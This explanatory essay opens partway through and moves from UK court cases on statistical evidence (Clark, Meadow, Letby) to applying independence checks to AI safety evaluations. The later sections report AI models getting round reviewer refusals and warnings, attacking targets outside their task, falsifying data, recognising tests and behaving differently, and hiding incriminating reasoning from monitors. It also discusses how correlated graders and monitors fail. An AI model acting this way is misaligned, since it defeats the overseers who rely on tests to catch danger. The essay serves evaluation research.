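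Under this rule, a court cannot convict a parent only because repeated infant deaths are rare. The CONI records suggest this is sensible, since families with two SIDS deaths outnumbered families with two probable homicides by nine to one. Some of the SIDS pairs may have been missed murders, but if courts had presumed guilt in every such case, they would have convicted many innocent parents.

The government ordered a review of all 298 cases from the previous ten years in which a court had found a parent or carer guilty of killing a child. According to Dawid, reviewers had finished 97 cases by the spring of 2004 and recommended an appeal or a referral to the CCRC in five. That December, the Attorney General announced that 28 cases gave cause for concern. Most of the convictions therefore survived the review, which suggests that few depended on the kind of reasoning the court had criticised.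 The review also covered thousands of family court cases in which local authorities had taken children from mothers suspected of harming them.

Dawid worried that courts would now overcorrect and reject all statistical argument. He thought statistics could still be useful, for example in estimating how much a medical or genetic finding should change the odds of natural versus unnatural death.

### Meadow and the General Medical Council

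Sally Clark's father complained about Meadow to the General Medical Council (GMC), and after a hearing in 2005 a panel ordered Meadow's name removed from the medical register. The case against him was that he had given a misleading statistic in a murder trial without saying that the subject was outside his expertise. He had not passed on the CESDI report's warnings, and his comparison with the Grand National made the figure more memorable.

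Meadow's defence was that he had taken the calculation from the report rather than invented it. CAUSEweb takes the title of its commentary from his plea that he was quoting the statistics and not pretending to be a statistician. The lawyers on both sides also had the report and could have asked him about its warnings. In January 2002 he described the statistics as a minor diversion from the medical evidence.

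The High Court accepted most of this defence in February 2006. It found that he had made one honest mistake, of a kind many people make, and deserved criticism for not admitting the limits of his expertise, but that this was not serious professional misconduct. It also ruled that professional bodies could not discipline an expert witness over honest evidence unless the trial judge had referred the matter to them.

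In October 2006 the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the High Court's ruling on immunity, so the GMC can discipline a doctor for evidence given in court. By two to one, it agreed with the High Court that Meadow's conduct did not amount to serious professional misconduct. The Master of the Rolls, Sir Anthony Clarke, dissented. He considered it serious misconduct for an eminent doctor to give evidence in a murder trial on a subject he was not qualified to discuss.

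Supporters of Meadow feared that punishing honest mistakes would discourage doctors from testifying in child abuse cases, where courts badly need them. This is a fair concern about the penalty. The courts cleared Meadow of serious misconduct, but everyone involved in the 2006 proceedings accepted that his statistic was wrong. He shared the blame for its effect with the researchers who had published the multiplied figure, the barrister who asked him for it, and the lawyers who did not object.

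### DNA, shoe prints and current guidance

In 2000, Clark's lawyers relied on guidance from *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), two appeals that the Court of Appeal decided together. If one man in a million has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, about 26 men in the United Kingdom have it, so a match alone does not identify the culprit. But if other evidence puts one of the 26 near the scene, the match becomes very strong evidence against him.

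The court recommended wording for judges to use in cases with few possible matches. The judge tells the jurors that probably only four or five men in the area could have left the stain, that the defendant is one of them, and that they must decide on all the evidence whether they are sure he left it. This avoids the prosecutor's fallacy because the jurors hear about the other men who match.

In a similar direction at Clark's trial, the judge would have told the jury how many families like hers lose two babies to SIDS and how many lose two to murder, then asked them which group her family belonged to. The judge would have needed an estimate for murder, which nobody had offered.

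Courts can accept a multiplied probability when the assumptions behind it have support, as with DNA evidence. Forensic scientists measure several markers, points on the genome where people differ, and multiply the frequencies of the variants they find. Dawid explains that the individual frequencies come from large databases and that accepted genetic theory justifies multiplying them.

The theory does not extend to close relatives, because brothers inherit their DNA from the same parents. If a tenth of the population would match at each of ten markers, the chance that an unrelated man matches at all ten is 1 in 10 billion. Two brothers have at least a one in four chance of matching at any one marker, so the chance that a brother matches at all ten is at least 1 in about a million, roughly 10,000 times higher. An expert therefore has to use a different calculation when a brother is a suspect.

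The Court of Appeal has been much less willing to let experts take juries through Bayes' theorem. In another 1996 case, also about a man named Adams, it said that the method plunged jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". In *R v T* (2010) it went further. An expert had compared a shoe print from a murder scene with the defendant's trainers and told the jury that there was "moderate" scientific support for a match. His notes showed that he had multiplied four likelihood ratios:

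| Feature of the print | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Sole pattern | 5 |
| Size | 10 |
| Wear | 2 |
| Damage | 1 |
| Product | 100 |

The jury did not hear about this calculation. The court quashed the conviction, objecting to the lack of openness and the weak data on how common such shoes were. It ruled that footwear experts should not use this kind of formula, but accepted such methods for DNA and perhaps for other fields with a firm statistical basis.

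The court had good reason to demand that experts disclose their calculations, but many statisticians thought it had drawn the wrong conclusion about the formula. An expert who says "moderate support" has still judged how common the shoes are. Without the numbers, nobody can ask where the figure of 10 for size came from, or whether some sizes are more common with that sole pattern.

The Criminal Procedure Rules now require experts to tell the court when a question falls outside their expertise. Under this rule, Meadow would have had to tell the court that the statistical question was outside his expertise before he multiplied the probabilities. The accompanying practice directions encourage judges to consider the quality of an expert's data and whether the opinion properly allows for uncertainty.

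From 2010 the Royal Statistical Society published a series of guides for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists to help them spot such problems. In 2017 it produced another for advocates with the Inns of Court College of Advocacy, which trains barristers. The guides cover subjects including independence and the prosecutor's fallacy. Green was also an author of the Society's 2022 report on nurses and doctors accused of killing patients. In it, the Society repeats its 2001 demand that courts use only qualified statisticians for statistical evidence, and urges investigators to consult them too. No court has to follow the advice in these publications.

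### The Lucy Letby case

The 2022 report came out a few weeks before the trial of Lucy Letby, a nurse on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital. She is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. The prosecution showed the jury a chart of 25 suspicious incidents, with Letby on duty for every one, but did not give them a probability like Meadow's. No statistician testified about the chart.

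A chart of this kind can suggest that coincidence is impossible without anyone stating a number. How much it proves depends on how investigators chose the incidents. In an invented example, a ward has 60 emergencies in a year and one nurse is present for 25. If investigators regard an emergency as suspicious partly because she was there, their chart could show her present at 25 out of 25. The same chart would be strong evidence if they had chosen the incidents from a complete list, on medical grounds alone and without knowing who was on duty. The prosecution's main medical expert said he had identified suspicious events before he knew of any suspect. Letby's critics and defenders still disagree about how independent the final selection was. The same problem with selecting incidents arose in the de Berk case.

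The Court of Appeal twice refused Letby permission to appeal in 2024, and neither application relied on statistics. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) received a preliminary application from her lawyers on 3 February 2025. The Justice Gap's *CCRC publishes timeline for Letby application* (2026) shows that more expert reports and legal arguments followed throughout the year. The commission said in February 2026 that its review was under way. It must decide whether there is a real possibility that the Court of Appeal would overturn a conviction, not whether Letby is innocent.

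As in Clark's case, the main challenge to Lucy Letby's convictions is medical. An international panel of doctors argues that the babies died or collapsed from natural causes and poor care. Letby's barrister says the CCRC has 31 reports by 26 experts, according to The Justice Gap's *CPS says no charges against Lucy Letby in relation to further allegations*. The Court of Appeal could therefore decide a future appeal on the medical evidence without examining the chart, much as it decided Clark's on the laboratory results.

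Other official decisions in 2026 did not settle whether the convictions are safe. In January the Crown Prosecution Service decided not to charge Letby over nine more babies, because the evidence did not meet its standard for prosecution. Six families asked for a review, but Henrys (2026) reports in *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld* that a second prosecutor upheld the decision. In September the judge who led a public inquiry into events at the hospital found a "complete failure" to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026). That inquiry took the verdicts as its starting point and did not re-examine them.

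In November 2026 Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review of her convictions because of reported concerns about the clinical safety record of Professor Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert. International Business Times UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that the lawyers also alleged failures to disclose information.

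## Applying the checks to signs that an AI system is dangerous

Companies that build AI systems also have to reach one verdict from many findings. Before releasing a model, they test whether it ignores restrictions, deceives users or could help someone build a weapon. A danger indicator is any test result or observation that counts as evidence that the system is dangerous. Several indicators can share a source, as the medical findings against Clark did, and so can reassuring results.

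### How developers reach a verdict

Developers usually release a major new model with a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives some of the rates of misbehaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
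| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning that Astra more often behaved as its developers intended. OpenAI said its interpretation of the results took into account the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model could tell a test from real use.

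Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also gives its verdicts in words. Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, describes this method bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), on a later Anthropic model: "a bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe".

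Neither OpenAI's account of its alignment tests nor Anthropic's summary multiplies the results into a probability of danger, but anyone who tries to put a number on such evidence might do so, wrongly assuming that the results are independent. A verdict in words can rest on the same assumption, as when a reader treats five good results as five separate reasons for confidence.

### Three warnings from one grader

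Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses three warnings. Each goes off for 80 percent of dangerous systems (its hit rate) and 5 percent of harmless ones (its false alarm rate), so its likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16. If all three go off, multiplying their ratios gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096. If 1 system in 1,000 is dangerous, the prior odds of 1 to 999 then become 4,096 to 999, or about an 80 percent probability of danger.

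Now suppose that all three warnings come from one grader, a language model that reads records of what the tested system did. For 2 percent of harmless systems, the grader misfires and raises all three. The remaining harmless systems set off each warning independently, with a probability of about 3.06 percent, which keeps each warning's overall false alarm rate at 5 percent. The chance that a harmless system sets off all three is:

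0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306³ = 0.02003

If the warnings are independent among dangerous systems, the chance that a dangerous system sets off all three is 0.8³, or 0.512. The true likelihood ratio is then 0.512/0.02003, or about 26, and the probability of danger is 2.5 percent.

Among a million systems, 1,000 would be dangerous, and 512 of those would set off every warning. About 20,000 harmless systems would also set off every warning, whereas multiplication predicts only 125, so the dependence ratio among harmless systems is 160.

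One warning alone would give a probability of 1.6 percent, so the other two add very little. As with the pathologist's two signs, a partial result would be stronger evidence than a full one. Exactly two warnings out of three have a likelihood ratio of about 144 and give a probability of 13 percent. An evaluator who sees all three should check the grader before drawing conclusions about the system.

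The next table varies how often the grader misfires.

| Harmless systems on which the grader misfires | Likelihood ratio of three warnings | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 458 | 31% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 101 | 9% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 26 | 2.5% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

If a shared cause makes all the warnings misfire on even 1 harmless system in 1,000, the likelihood ratio falls to about a ninth of what multiplication gives. A developer who checked each warning separately would not notice, because each has a false alarm rate of 5 percent in every row.

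### Three tests that the same system can recognise

The same mistake can also make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose each of three tests misses 10 percent of dangerous systems. Multiplication gives a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, that a dangerous system passes all three. But suppose 5 percent of dangerous systems recognise every test and behave well until it is over. The other 95 percent must then pass each test with a probability of about 5.26 percent, to keep the overall miss rate at 10 percent. The chance of passing all three is:

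0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = 0.0501

Out of 1,000 dangerous systems, about 50 would pass every test, not one. More tests of the same kind would hardly help:

| Tests | Miss rate by multiplication | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Ten | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |
| Three, plus a check of another kind that misses half | 0.05% | 2.5% |

The check in the last row might be a review of how the system behaved in real use. It misses half of all dangerous systems, but because it also catches half of those that recognise tests, it helps more than seven extra tests that each catch 90 percent.

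### Models that notice they are in a test

There is good evidence that models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial settings, reading the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. The Astra card reports that this reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest effort setting and 41.1 percent at another, where the figure for GPT-5.5, an older model, was 27.7 percent. Apollo concluded that, with this much awareness and only three days for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

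Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested can miss some of its awareness of the test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness that did not always appear in its written reasoning. This problem may be worse in newer models. OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

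A model doesn't always behave better when it notices a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar real use. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it meets while working. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to the Infobae news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

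The models' behavior depended on which test they thought they were taking. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect warnings did so 61.3 percent of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading respected the warning only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they took it for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

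So when a model recognises a test, the result can be a false alarm as well as missed danger. The study covered only six models and matched the tests to real cases only approximately. It also doesn't show how a dangerous model would behave, and the 5 percent in the example is still a guess. But a model's belief about what a test is for could easily affect several similar tests at once, which would make it a shared cause of their results.

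### Graders that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models, because nobody could read tens of thousands of records. For the coding tasks in the Astra card, one language model simulated Astra's tools, another judged how realistic the simulation was, and an automated monitor flagged misbehaviour. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

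A grader from another company may be less independent than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test questions and 71 on another, and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong answers and models pick among them at random, two models that are both wrong will agree a third of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link between the models. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so two strong graders could be less independent than two weak ones.

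Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, every accurate model gives the same right answer and is marked wrong. That would help explain why the best models agree most, and it would mean they share fewer real faults than the figures indicate.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors always rose and fell together. The paper suggests several shared causes, including overlapping training data and similar training methods. But these correlations overstate the models' shared faults. Two excellent forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads will make the same error on every toss, because the error comes from the coin. The paper also suggests that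 the models had seen the answers to some questions in training.

Neither study measured errors in safety grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) comes closer, because it used language models to judge the answers of dozens of others. The three papers give developers good reason to test whether two graders fail on the same cases before treating their agreement as confirmation.

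### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people have started to experiment with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. The method works well if separately written programs fail independently. If they do, and each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

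Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Jack Ganssle writes on his engineering blog that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level for the problem they had set.

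The programs failed together even though the programmers had worked separately, so shared failures can occur without copying. Some inputs may be harder than others, which would make the failures dependent for the same reason that deaths are dependent when families have different risks. In the three-version example, if all three programs fail on just 1 input in 10,000, the majority is wrong more than 30 times as often as it would be if the failures were independent.

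This was one experiment on one problem, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment. It does show that having separate authors is not enough to justify multiplying failure rates, though it doesn't show that a second version is useless. The same caution applies to tests or graders from separate companies.

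### The checks applied to a system card

Anyone who wanted to multiply likelihood ratios from a system card would need to know what share of dangerous systems fail each test and what share of harmless ones do. The Astra card instead reports how often one model misbehaved in one setting. For example, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. This is a precise estimate for that task, but all 10,000 runs come from one system. OpenAI also made many tests deliberately hard and warned that their failure rates do not describe ordinary use.

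OpenAI avoided one fault that weakened the CESDI figure, where researchers used the same deaths to choose the risk factors and to estimate the rates. It built some of its tests after Astra's training had finished, including the ones about the automatic reviewer and about warnings, so Astra could not have learned to pass those tests.

Independence is doubtful even when different organisations run the tests, because the organisations may word their tests in similar ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. If every test in a set stated its limits this clearly, Astra could pass them all and still overstep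 when a user's instructions were vague.

To measure how strong the dependence is, one has to examine the suspected shared cause directly. OpenAI did this for the 54,218 coding tasks in its simulation, where Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34, or 53 percent fewer. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8 percent, so awareness might have explained the improvement. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra had 57 percent fewer flags. Awareness that appeared in the reasoning therefore does not explain the difference, but the recount could not exclude tasks where a model was aware of the test without its reasoning showing it.

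A second shared cause, which is harder to exclude, is that misbehaviour may have become less visible, and this could explain some of the drop. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these tasks by judging the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra puts less incriminating information into that reasoning than Sol does. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the reasoning, so this probably matters more for subtle misbehaviour.

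The next check is what the multiplied figure measures. A harmless system has a 1 in 8,000 chance (5 percent cubed) of setting off three warnings. Reading that as the chance that a system with three warnings is harmless would be the prosecutor's fallacy. Calculating the chance that it is harmless requires a base rate, which nobody has for dangerous AI systems. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1 system in 10 were dangerous, the probability that a system with three warnings from the faulty grader is dangerous would be 74 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

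The base rate matters just as much for a system that passes. Suppose 1 system in 10 is dangerous and 9 in 10 harmless systems pass all three tests. If 5 percent of dangerous systems recognise every test and so pass all three, the probability that a system with three passes is dangerous is about 1 in 160. Multiplying a dangerous system's chances of passing each test, as if they were independent, would give 1 in 8,100.

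The last check is how the tests combine with other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that search for failures. Infobae reports that such audits caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Three different methods are less likely to share a fault than three similar tests, but they still can.

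A project that Apollo began with OpenAI in November 2026 shows how. As Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

- training did not reward such behaviour
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it in use inside the company
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

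The four claims are not independent. If the last one is false, the evidence for the second and third is also weaker, because evaluators rely partly on a model's reasoning to tell a deliberate act from a mistake. So even if each claim has a 10 percent chance of being false, we can't simply multiply to put the chance that all four are false at 1 in 10,000. Apollo plans to report its methods and limitations as well as its conclusions, so readers should be able to see which findings depend on the same evidence.

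### Where the comparison with a court fails

Nobody could rerun the lives of the Clark brothers to see whether their deaths were independent, but evaluators can rerun a test of an AI system with one thing changed and compare the results. AISI did this with its instructions, and Hsu and Arnesen did it with the stated purpose of a test. Evaluators can also easily give the same records to another grader.

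Developers can also measure joint results directly, which makes multiplication unnecessary. In one set of tests, OpenAI let an attacker try repeatedly to get harmful help from Astra, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. A developer could similarly count how often the three warnings occur together. Among 500 systems known to be harmless, the faulty grader would raise all three for about 10, compared with an expected 0.06 if the warnings were independent. Even a few such cases would be enough to reject independence.

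Showing that a joint failure is very rare takes far more data. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 dangerous system in 1,000 passes every test, a developer would have to test about 3,000 dangerous systems and find that none passes them all. No developer has that many, and versions of one model would provide less evidence because they share its training. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, similarly argues that no practical experiment can justify assuming independence in N-version programs when the required failure rate is extremely low.

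AI systems also change faster than families do. OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A dependence ratio measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's, so evaluators would have to keep measuring it.

The consequences of error also differ. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free so that it convicts fewer innocent ones, and it gives the accused the benefit of any doubt about a number. A developer has no duty to give a model the same benefit. Delaying a harmless system wastes money and time, but releasing a dangerous one could injure many people. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, it makes sense to hold a release whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1 percent.

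By that standard, three warnings from the faulty grader justify a delay even though the probability of danger is only 2.5 percent, far too low for a criminal conviction. Multiplying the probabilities would give 80 percent and lead to the same delay, but a developer who believed that figure might abandon a harmless system when it should be checking the grader.

The error can do more damage when a system passes its tests. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the developer should hold back any system with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. In the example where 1 system in 10 is dangerous, the developer should hold the system back based on the correct figure of 1 in 160, but would release it based on the multiplied figure of 1 in 8,100.
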